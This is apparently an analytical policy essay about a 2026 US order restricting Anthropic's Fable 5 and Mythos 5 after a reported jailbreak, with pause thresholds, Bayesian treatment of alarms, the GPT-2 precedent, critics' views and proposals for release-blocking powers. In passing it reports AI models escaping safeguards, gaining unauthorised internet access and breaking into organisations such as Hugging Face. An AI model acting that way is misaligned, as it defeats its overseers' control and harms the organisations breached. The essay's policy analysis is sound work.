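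It published no estimate of L or C, so outsiders cannot tell what threshold it applied. Exact figures would be guesses, but estimating r even roughly would have required an official to consider what else attackers could use.

### Why a short pause needs less evidence than a ban

Using the same invented numbers, suppose that switching a model off for two weeks causes a loss of 1. A year-long ban then causes a loss of 26. If the ban would prevent half of a loss of 100, the threshold is 26/50, so the authority should be at least 52% sure that the threat is real before imposing it.

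The authority could instead switch the model off for two weeks, test the claim, and keep the model off for the rest of the year only if the test confirms the threat. It then gives up 1 for certain, and the remaining 25 only with probability p. This prevents an expected loss of 50p, so the plan is worthwhile when 50p is greater than 1 + 25p, which means when p is above 4%. This assumes that the test is always right, which no real test is, but the gap between 4% and 52% leaves plenty of room for error.

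However, the authority could run the same test with the model still on and avoid the losses a pause would cause. Switching the model off first makes sense only if much of the harm could happen during those two weeks. If the 50 units of preventable loss were spread evenly over the year, only about 2 would fall in the first two weeks, and the pause would have to meet the same 52% threshold as the ban. If 20 would fall in that period, because attackers rush to use a jailbreak before someone closes it, the threshold drops to 5%.

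The argument for pausing a model before harm is proven therefore depends heavily on the harm happening quickly. Quick harm is plausible for a jailbreak that strangers can copy from a web page. It is less plausible for a weapon that takes a novice months of laboratory work, unless the model provides the crucial instructions at the start and the novice no longer needs the model after that.

The June controls lasted 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew them after reviewing the "diversion risks", or the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands. Officials did undo the pause, as Sacks had said they would, but some of its effects may last longer. Thezvi predicted permanent damage to foreign trust in American AI, and a hospital abroad that lost its AI supplier overnight might well sign with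 a different one, even after the first comes back. A pause is easier to reverse than a theft of secrets, but any lasting harm it does belongs in C.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Five months after the order, Anthropic took a precaution of its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei explains that the company had decided to require better alignment, and better protection for the model's weights, than it had at the time.

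No incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay, so it is a purer case of precaution than OpenAI's delay in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's delay came after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Amodei did not claim that a particular disaster was likely. Anthropic's delay makes sense if stolen weights or a badly aligned model would be very hard to put right, and if a six-week wait is acceptable to make either less likely. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

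Delaying the training run may do very little to slow AI down. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. That is about one day for every two or three weeks the training run is delayed. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. Lifland forecasts that this would have a larger effect if the company keeps it up, delaying AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's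 forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. It explains that researchers would carry on with the previous model during the wait, and that this model is only slightly worse. These forecasts all come from a single forecasting model and concern unprecedented events, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

A delay of two or three days would mean a tiny r if the aim were to postpone dangerous AI, but Amodei gave a different aim. If six weeks of work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay could prevent a good deal of harm without postponing any ability. Outsiders have no good way to check whether the weights have become harder to steal. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was describing an ordinary gap as a pause.

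Slowing down alone also has limits, as Amodei acknowledges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants the whole field to improve its models more slowly, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". If only one company slows down, customers and researchers can move to its rivals, and r stays low. If all the leading companies slow down together, each loses less ground to the others, and r rises. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

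### Whether precaution would justify banning anything

The formula's weakness is that anyone who wants to ban a technology can imagine a loss large enough to justify the ban. With a cost of 1 and an r of 0.5, a loss of 10 million lowers the threshold to one in five million, and hardly anyone can be that sure that a new model, or a new vaccine, is harmless. A government could therefore use the formula to ban whatever it disliked without producing any evidence.

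The same trick works in the other direction, since someone can imagine that the restricted model would have found the flaw that later brings down a power grid, or that the delay lets a dictatorship take the lead. C becomes enormous too, and the formula no longer favours either side. Supporters of precaution therefore need to describe how the harm would come about, and offer some evidence that it could, before they put a large L into the calculation. They also have to describe the restriction's downsides as carefully as the harm they fear.

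A time limit helps because it caps the losses from a mistaken restriction. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a mild example. The model turned out to be harmless, but thezvi's *Claude Mythos* still calls the concern "highly reasonable" at the time, because OpenAI did not know what the model could do. The company lost little by waiting. A permanent ban on the same evidence would have been a serious mistake, and people might never have learned that the model was harmless.

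Time limits don't work if officials renew them automatically. Twenty-six consecutive two-week pauses amount to a one-year ban, so the authority should have to produce more evidence at each renewal. This is fair because it has had time to test the claim by the second pause. If it hasn't run any tests, it is responsible for the remaining uncertainty and can no longer use it as a good reason to keep restricting the model.

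The June order met these conditions only in part. Sacks said it would end once the jailbreak was patched, and it did end within weeks. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* grants that an export control can buy time and that time "is worth something", but objects that the government published no threshold or technical finding and provided no independent review or way to contest the decision. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that the restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, as Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. Such standards would let a company know in advance what could get its model switched off and what it would have to show to restore access.

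## The case against restricting models on the evidence offered so far

Many critics of the June order also wanted standards in place before the government switched anything off. On Sunday 14 June, two days after the order, security professionals addressed an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The letter, organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks (quoted in DIGIT). SC Media gives its title as *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. People kept signing it for days, so press reports give different totals: over 40 by Sunday evening in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), about 100 on Monday in Fortune (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles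 cyber defenders* (2026).

The signatories' main worry was that defenders would lose more than attackers. They and other critics also argued that attackers could switch to other models, that AI companies profit from making their products sound dangerous, and that the government was using safety as an excuse to punish Anthropic. These arguments are independent of one another and don't all lead to the same conclusion.

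### The loss to defenders

Moussouris, who signed the letter, makes the most detailed case. Her analysis for Luta Security describes defence as a repeated cycle of finding a flaw, fixing it, and testing the fix. Testing often means attempting the attack, so a filter that stops a model from helping intruders can also stop it from helping a maintainer finish a repair. Intruders can replace that help more easily than maintainers can. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy restricts defenders but not attackers. A hospital's security team may have to wait for lawyers to approve a new supplier, while a criminal can try a Chinese model or a stolen account the same afternoon.

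Moussouris cites two precedents. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among dozens of countries that she later helped renegotiate, added "intrusion software" to their control list. The wording was so broad that it covered the urgent exchange of information after a break-in. Her July follow-up for Luta Security adds a case from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers exploited. Officials have clearly written such rules badly before. But the encryption precedent fits less well, because encryption mainly protects people, whereas a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it.

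Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports in Transformer that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. Krikorian concludes that the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and repair flaws. This weakens the case that defenders suffered badly in June, because a project with a long queue of repairs loses little from going 18 days without a tool that finds more flaws. The loss is greater for projects that also relied on the model to write repairs, and for well-staffed projects like Firefox that can keep up.

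The signatories' own complaint about Fable 5 slightly weakens their case. They said its filters were so sensitive that they became "a source of humor" among security workers on launch day, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. If the model refused basic defensive tasks, defenders can't have lost very much when it went offline. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, though some organisations got it back after two weeks.

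Stamos feared a longer-lasting loss, telling Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Other experts warned that companies might remove useful abilities to avoid the same treatment as Anthropic. Moussouris wrote in July that every American developer was under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters. Anthropic's new classifier is an example, since it flags more harmless requests than the old one, but she does not name another company that has adopted such a filter.

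This is a good argument against cutting off everyone at once and for letting trusted defenders keep access, but it does not show that the general public should have the same model. It also hardly applies to biology, where the equivalent of a software patch may be a vaccine that takes months or years to develop.

### Substitutes for attackers

The signatories conceded that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but said they are "not uniquely good". Krikorian points out that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the order, and that another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. The US government can't switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Krikorian admits that none of this proves that these models match Mythos, although GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in a British government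 test.

This argument and the previous one are consistent only if attackers switch models faster than defenders, as Capdevielle suggests. If GPT-5.5 or Kimi can do the same work as Mythos, defenders can switch to them too and lose little from a restriction. If only Mythos can do the work, a restriction also takes something away from attackers. Commey's model also assumes that attackers switch faster, but in it ordinary defenders still gain somewhat more than sophisticated attackers from a public release a year later.

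Moussouris argues that the order inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. She also writes that Chinese models are improving partly through distillation of American ones. That supports the case for restriction, because if the substitutes come partly from copying American frontier models, cutting off access to those models should delay them too. Eighteen days is too short to tell whether the order had that effect.

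Officials replied that no other model had reached Mythos's level in June. If they were right, the argument that attackers could get similar capabilities elsewhere was premature until other models caught up. That argument eventually becomes true of any model, since every new release raises the baseline, so it has to rest on what attackers can get on the day of the decision.

Where equally good models are available, restricting one company prevents little. A supporter of restrictions might propose restricting all comparable American models, which would cover GPT-5.5 but not Kimi. However, if the danger is that a model will act against its own operators, the existence of comparable models does not make that model safer.

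### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

Other critics distrust the warnings themselves, because they come from companies with something to sell. The example they usually give is GPT-2.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue in fairly coherent prose. It produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

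OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", although The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes it to the company. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, still criticised the company that month for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

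OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with a 355-million-parameter model in May, a 774-million-parameter model in August, and the full version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, its 2019 report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, who announced that he had replicated the model and intended to publish it as an act of defiance.

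Outside partners meanwhile studied the risks. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the best GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In November, however, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

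That finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because until then OpenAI had released only the smaller versions. OpenAI was also more inclined to release the full model because readers rated its output only slightly more credible than the August model's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. But the August model was available only because OpenAI had released it. The full model's gain over the May model, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large.

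GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, and some people thought at the time that OpenAI had made too much of it. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, partly conceded the point in a later essay, which Willison (2024) quotes. Clark thought that people who forecast AI risks can be right about what will happen but have a poor record of predicting when and at what scale.

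In April 2026, Anthropic became the first major developer to withhold a model as too dangerous since GPT-2, according to Scientific American. Clark and Dario Amodei had both co-written the GPT-2 announcement. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses them of repeating the same "scare, hype, release" tactic for seven years.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, dismissed the alarm in a post on X that read "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* quotes the post, a reply to the security firm Aisle, which had claimed that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of Anthropic's analysis. Unlike Marcus's charge, LeCun's implies that the people issuing the warnings believe them.

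Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, listed three facts missing from Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of unknown flaws: the rate of false positives (sound code that the model reports as flawed), a comparison with existing security tools, and the amount of human review. She did so in a thread on X that CCStartup summarises. The AI Now Institute also quotes her objection that withholding the model makes it harder for independent experts to check the claims.

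A count of the real flaws a model finds means little without its rate of false positives. If a model finds 1,000 real flaws and raises 200 false alarms, a reviewer reads 1.2 reports for each real flaw. With 49,000 false alarms, the reviewer reads 50, which at an hour each is more than a week's work, and a novice attacker might never pick out the real one. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie note that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in already fixed code. They ask for independent audits but also regard Anthropic's decision to withhold the model as evidence of seriousness.

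False positives matter less if the model can also write a working attack, because running the attack shows whether the flaw is real. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox, Mythos Preview wrote working attacks far more often than its predecessor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer who doesn't work for an AI company, described months of obviously wrong security reports written by AI, until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". He was talking about AI tools in general, so his remark is better evidence for the wider trend than for Anthropic's claims about one model. The Decoder also quotes Willison, who called such warnings a great way to build buzz but expected that Anthropic's caution was justified this time.

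*Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of far more widespread AI-enabled attacks within months. AI models had by then escaped test environments and breached several organisations, so the companies were not just speculating, though a sceptic can point out that many of them sell AI or security products.

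The charge of hype is a reason to distrust a developer's unsupported word. But it cannot show that a model is harmless, because a company can profit from a true warning. In June Anthropic was losing business and stood to gain from making the danger look small, so anyone who discounts its April warnings because it had a commercial interest should also discount its June reassurances.

### Suspicions of a pretext

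Some critics worried more about the power to switch off the model than about the model itself. Kevin Frazier (2026) makes this case in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Frazier asks whether people can know the rules that apply to them, whether they can adjust their behaviour in advance, and whether officials act only where they have clear authority. The June order did badly on the first test because Anthropic had to announce it when the government had not, and on the second because hardly anyone had expected export controls on a model. Frazier also doubts that the law allowed the order.

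Frazier adds that the government should treat like cases alike. If advanced cyber abilities justified the order, the Commerce Department should have been sending letters to other developers with comparable models. Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans to do so.

The administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract gave critics a reason to suspect that safety was a pretext. EFF considers the subsequent supply chain label to be unconstitutional retaliation, and a court has issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Senator Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic" but had been willing to weaken export controls elsewhere. Krikorian adds that the administration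 told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while the order took effect, which left outsiders with one less way to check the government's account.

There is also evidence that the government was not using safety as a pretext to punish Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little obvious reason to help punish it. Amazon's researchers had found a real, if minor, gap in the safeguards, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. Officials also explained that they had singled out one company because other models fell short of Mythos.

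The officials may still have had mixed motives. Officials who dislike a company may be quicker to believe bad news about it and less willing to listen to its defence. The best test would be how the same officials respond to a similar jailbreak of an equally capable model from a company they like. If no rival had reached Mythos's level in June, as they claimed, that test was not yet possible.

The worry about pretexts extends to speech. Also writing for Cato, Juan Londono warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers constitutionally protected expression. EFF recalls its challenge to the encryption controls of the 1990s, which helped establish that the First Amendment protects software code as speech. An official who can switch off a model because of secret evidence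 could also do so because of how the model answers election questions, and the public might not be able to tell which was the real reason.

If the order was a pretext, it was an abuse of power even if Fable 5 was dangerous, but an official's bad motive would not make the model safe. The argument supports limiting the government's power to restrict models, for example with published thresholds and a right of appeal. It does not settle whether the government should have that power once those limits exist.

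### Opponents of this order and opponents of any restriction

Most of these critics would accept some restrictions. The signatories of the open letter asked for a better way to assess risks, and Warner thought that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be warranted. EFF grants that real cybersecurity risks may ultimately justify limited regulation. Krikorian was inclined to believe the people who had seen the security briefings, but objected that the government had no published rules for acting on such briefings. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus felt "that we were played", but still took the Mythos demonstration as proof that regulation needed attention.

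Moussouris has little faith in export controls, but she wrote in July that only some guardrails should be removed, mainly those most likely to hinder defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, she called for AI companies and government testers to be able to contain and monitor their models, and to tell anyone affected by an escape.

A smaller group opposes most AI regulation on principle. In May, before the order, Londono had urged the administration to avoid rigid rules that might hold back the technology before anyone understood its benefits, though he still wanted it to do something. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute condemned the order while distancing themselves from Anthropic's own ideas about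 regulation. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* objects to the order from a similar position, as its title suggests.

Better evidence would probably not have persuaded this smaller group, but it might have persuaded many who signed the open letter. The signatories had written that other models could do what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers. If Amazon's report had shown Fable 5 breaking into well-defended systems that no other model could break into, their claim would have been false, and they would have lost one of their main reasons for asking the government to back down.

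## The case for taking threat claims seriously and checking them

On 15 June 2026, three days after the order, thezvi considered what might explain it. Officials might have panicked over a misunderstanding, or they might be starting to take control of the leading AI companies. The White House might also have been right and faced a real emergency, whether or not it had justified itself well to Anthropic. Thezvi thought the emergency explanation unlikely but wrote, "We cannot rule this out until we can verify technical claims."

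On this view, a claim that a model is dangerous is a reason to test the model before accepting or dismissing the claim. Whether to switch the model off in the meantime is a separate decision, which depends on how much harm that would prevent during the test.

This position is harder to keep to than it sounds. In *The Once And Future Fable*, written just after the order, thezvi declined to say that Anthropic was clearly right about the facts, but thought it would be odd for the company to lie when the truth would soon come out. In the 15 June post, thezvi left open the possibility that the White House was right, but also wrote that "we now know" Amodei was correct to call the problem narrow and harmless. Two days later, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak at all. By then Moussouris had published her account of Amazon's report, and thezvi had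 seen nobody contradict it, but an account from one reader of the report could not show what the technique would do against hard targets.

### Why a false alarm does not settle the next one

A warning shouldn't be dismissed just because earlier ones came to nothing. GPT-2 was harmless, and Amazon's researchers apparently got nothing from Fable 5 that older models could not supply. But in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which showed that AI hacking was a real threat. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a subsequent bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The break-in doesn't vindicate the June order, though,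 since it involved another company's models and had nothing to do with Amazon's technique.

A false alarm should still lower trust in whoever raised it. Thezvi would have found the June warning much more believable if the head of CAISI had consulted his team and called the threat serious, and much less believable if Commerce officials had acted alone. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom thezvi quotes, had seen no sign that experts from CAISI or the NSA took part in the decision. If they didn't, the order is weak evidence of how reliable a warning from those experts would be.

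Bad motives behind a warning are not evidence that a model is safe, though some people dismiss warnings because of them. Suppose an official dislikes a company so much that he would call its model dangerous whatever the facts. His warning then carries no information, and a listener who had put the chance of danger at 5% should leave it at 5%. The listener should lower that estimate only if he has reason to think the official raises the alarm more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones. Officials also had Amazon's report in June, and an expert with a copy can check it without knowing anyone's motives.

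Whether officials acted sincerely or maliciously doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Krikorian argues in Transformer that nobody uses such an extreme tool against something they think is harmless. Unless the order was a pretext, that is a fair reason to believe that officials were frightened, but they could still have been wrong about what the model can do.

### How far an alarm should change anyone's mind

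Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how seriously to take an alarm, such as a warning from an outside tester. Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are dangerous enough to restrict, and that 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones trigger an alarm. Each alarm leads to an independent test, which clears 95% of harmless models but wrongly clears 10% of dangerous ones. These figures are invented. The table shows the results of both steps for 10,000 models.

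| Stage | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model at this stage is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Alarm sounds | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Alarm sounds, test clears the model | 40 | 1,805 | 2% |
| Alarm sounds, test does not clear it | 360 | 95 | 79% |

Each percentage is the share of models in that row that are dangerous. After an alarm, for example, it is 400 out of 2,300.

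Multiplying odds gives the same answer. Before the alarm, the odds that a model is dangerous are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A dangerous model is four times as likely as a harmless one to set off the alarm (0.80 / 0.20 = 4), so an alarm raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. A dangerous model is about a tenth as likely as a harmless one to pass the test (0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105), so a pass then lowers the odds to about 0.42 to 19, a probability of about 2%.

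Even after an alarm, the model is probably harmless, so someone who dismisses every alarm will be right 83% of the time and may mistake that record for good judgement. But dismissing every alarm leaves all 400 dangerous models in use, whereas ordering the test leaves only 40.

A person who starts by putting the chance that the model is dangerous at zero can't learn from the test, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. They have to blame every failure on a fault in the test. Someone who is certain that the model is dangerous has to do the same with every pass. But a severe sceptic who starts at 0.1% can still change their mind. The alarm raises the chance to only 0.4%, but a failed test then raises it to about 7%, and a second failed test, if it is independent of the first, raises it to about 56%.

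Axios, as quoted by thezvi, reported that at least five other companies called officials at about the same time as Amazon. Six independent alarms of the quality assumed here would raise a 5% chance to above 99%. If the other five companies had only heard about Amazon's finding, officials had one alarm, and the chance stays at 17%. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the alarms were independent.

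The difficulty of the test matters too. Anthropic's comparison tests, for example, used only easy flaws. If such a test wrongly cleared 60% of dangerous models instead of 10%, a pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 17% to 12%.

### Claims that nobody can refute

An obvious objection to thezvi's caution is that almost no danger can be ruled out. Nobody can rule out, for example, that a new spreadsheet program will help someone plan a massacre. Saying that a model's danger can't be ruled out is not by itself evidence of danger, because this is true of any untested model, even a harmless one.

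A threat claim is stronger evidence once the model has failed a test that harmless models usually pass. In the table, that failure raises the chance that the threat is real from 17% to 79%. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons were closer to this situation. How close depends on how often a harmless model would have passed the same tests.

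Anyone who warns that a model is dangerous should say what the model can do, who could use it to cause harm, and what result would show the warning to be false. Because testers have limited time, they can reasonably leave claims with none of these details until last.

Officials could have put the June claim in that form. Thezvi gives the best argument for taking the jailbreak seriously despite its trivial results: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, what matters is that it got out. Thezvi would accept this argument in many other cases but thinks nothing got out in this one. Thezvi also proposes an experiment that could prove otherwise. The experiment would use valuable real-world code with an unpatched flaw that Mythos had managed to exploit but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the code with Fable 5, using Amazon's technique,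 while others tried with the two weaker models. If the person with Fable 5 did clearly better, officials would have been right to worry.

Testing one piece of code would not be enough to clear the model, since the technique might fail there and work elsewhere. The testers would also have to use a sealed copy of the system, because a successful attack on the real one would do the damage everyone wants to avoid. But the experiment would address the most important part of the dispute, which is what an attacker could do with the technique. Anthropic's account of a narrow jailbreak and Sacks's claim that the company refused to patch it can both be true, although Krikorian writes that they cannot, since a company can refuse to patch a fault it considers trivial. Even a recording of the phone calls would not show how much harm the technique could do.

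Secret evidence is a more serious difficulty. Officials may have intelligence that they can't publish without exposing a source, so a critic who refutes the public evidence may have answered only part of their case. A reader commenting on thezvi's post offers an extreme version of this idea, supposing that officials were scared of something they didn't want to admit to and asked Amazon to give them an excuse. If so, the public case would probably be weak, so its weakness can't count against the theory.

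Even a theory like this has checkable consequences. If a hidden danger in the models prompted the order, it is odd that officials lifted it after 18 days in return for a filter against one technique and four commitments, unless the danger had passed by then. The letter exempted Americans, but officials apparently expected the model to go offline for everyone, so the exemption is weak evidence of how grave they thought the threat was. Thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Amodei told Lutnick the order meant "we can't have the model out", and that Lutnick answered, "That's the point." This weakens the objection of another reader, who asks why officials facing a real threat would let every American keep access when a single compromised user would be enough.

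A judge or an expert with a security clearance can examine evidence that is kept secret from the public, and outsiders can then decide how far to trust the conclusion based on that person's independence and record. If officials refuse even that, outsiders have only the word of the people who want the restriction, which gives them little reason to change their minds. Thezvi would give the White House some deference when it asserts an emergency, and then look at the claims. That is sensible as long as the deference, like the restriction, has a time limit.

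### Deferring to every alarm

A government can also make the opposite mistake and restrict a model whenever anyone claims it is a threat. In the example, it would restrict 2,300 models, 1,900 of them harmless. If it tested them first and restricted only those that failed, it would restrict 455, 95 of them harmless.

The drawback of testing is that the test wrongly clears 40 dangerous models. If one of them could help someone kill a million people, a 2% chance that a cleared model is dangerous may still be above the threshold for acting. In that case, the government should pay for a better test before it lifts the restriction. It also needs to tell the developer this, because the developer will otherwise reasonably assume that passing the first test is enough.

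Real alarms may also be much less informative than the invented one. On 12 June Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If skilled testers can find a narrow jailbreak in any model, finding one doesn't help officials tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and a 5% chance stays at 5%. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because the UK AISI and Amazon's researchers quickly made progress against Fable 5's safeguards.

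Automatic restriction would also change how companies behave. A company could get a rival's model taken off the market just by finding a narrow jailbreak and reporting it to an official. Developers would have good reason to hide what their own testers found. Anthropic might well have kept quiet about the UK AISI's progress if disclosing it could have been enough to get Fable 5 banned.

### Proposals for a power to block releases

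Thezvi thought the June order might have one benefit, because it showed that the government would take a model down despite major economic and political consequences. Thezvi concluded that people should work out a good procedure before the next emergency, because officials without one may act anyway and do it badly.

Anthropic had published a plan for such a procedure that same week, two days before the order. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish what they found, and let an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted reports review it. A government agency could act on any of these grounds:

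1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

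Anthropic also lists safeguards against abuse of this power, which lawmakers could combine. They could require the agency to go to court for any remedy. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency might impose a provisional restriction that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could ask for a quick judicial review. Lawmakers could also limit the agency to the listed grounds, so that it could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

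That last option would have caused trouble in June if the threat had been as grave as officials feared. Amazon's warning reached the government two days after the release. With Fable 5's paperwork in order and its evaluation favourable, the agency would have had no grounds to act until Anthropic or an evaluator found the model dangerous. A law could address this by letting the agency impose a short provisional restriction after a credible outside report and requiring a new evaluation before the restriction expires.

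Amodei explains the plan in his essay of the same week. He compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He would base regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. Anthropic at first backed laws that required only transparency because he worried about legislating too early. He now thinks the risks have arrived, and gives Mythos Preview as the most emblematic example. He may want stricter rules if AI systems come to look less like aeroplanes and more like material for nuclear weapons.

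The comparison with aviation works well for the order of events, since a regulator can still ground an airliner if a fault turns up after it has passed its tests, but it is weaker for the tests themselves. Aircraft engineers know what load a wing has to bear and have decades of accident records to learn from. Anthropic concedes that evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline and that a mature system of independent evaluators does not exist yet. A user can also make an AI model more dangerous by finding a clever way to word a request, a risk that aircraft tests don't have to cover.

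OpenAI made a weaker proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment. Such an evaluator can still inform the public, but a developer that disagrees with a bad result could release the model anyway.

The proposals raise the question of motive again. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The size thresholds make the first accusation less convincing, because they exempt small competitors and cover Anthropic itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects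 to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning the race. That objection is a good reason to give the final decision to a public body, and Anthropic's plan would give it to an agency or a court.

Some commentators said in June that Anthropic had asked for regulation and deserved what it got. Thezvi compares this to telling someone who complained about a cold house that they can't object when somebody burns it down. Anthropic had supported a power to act on an outside assessment, with a court or a quick review to correct mistakes, and the June letter included neither.

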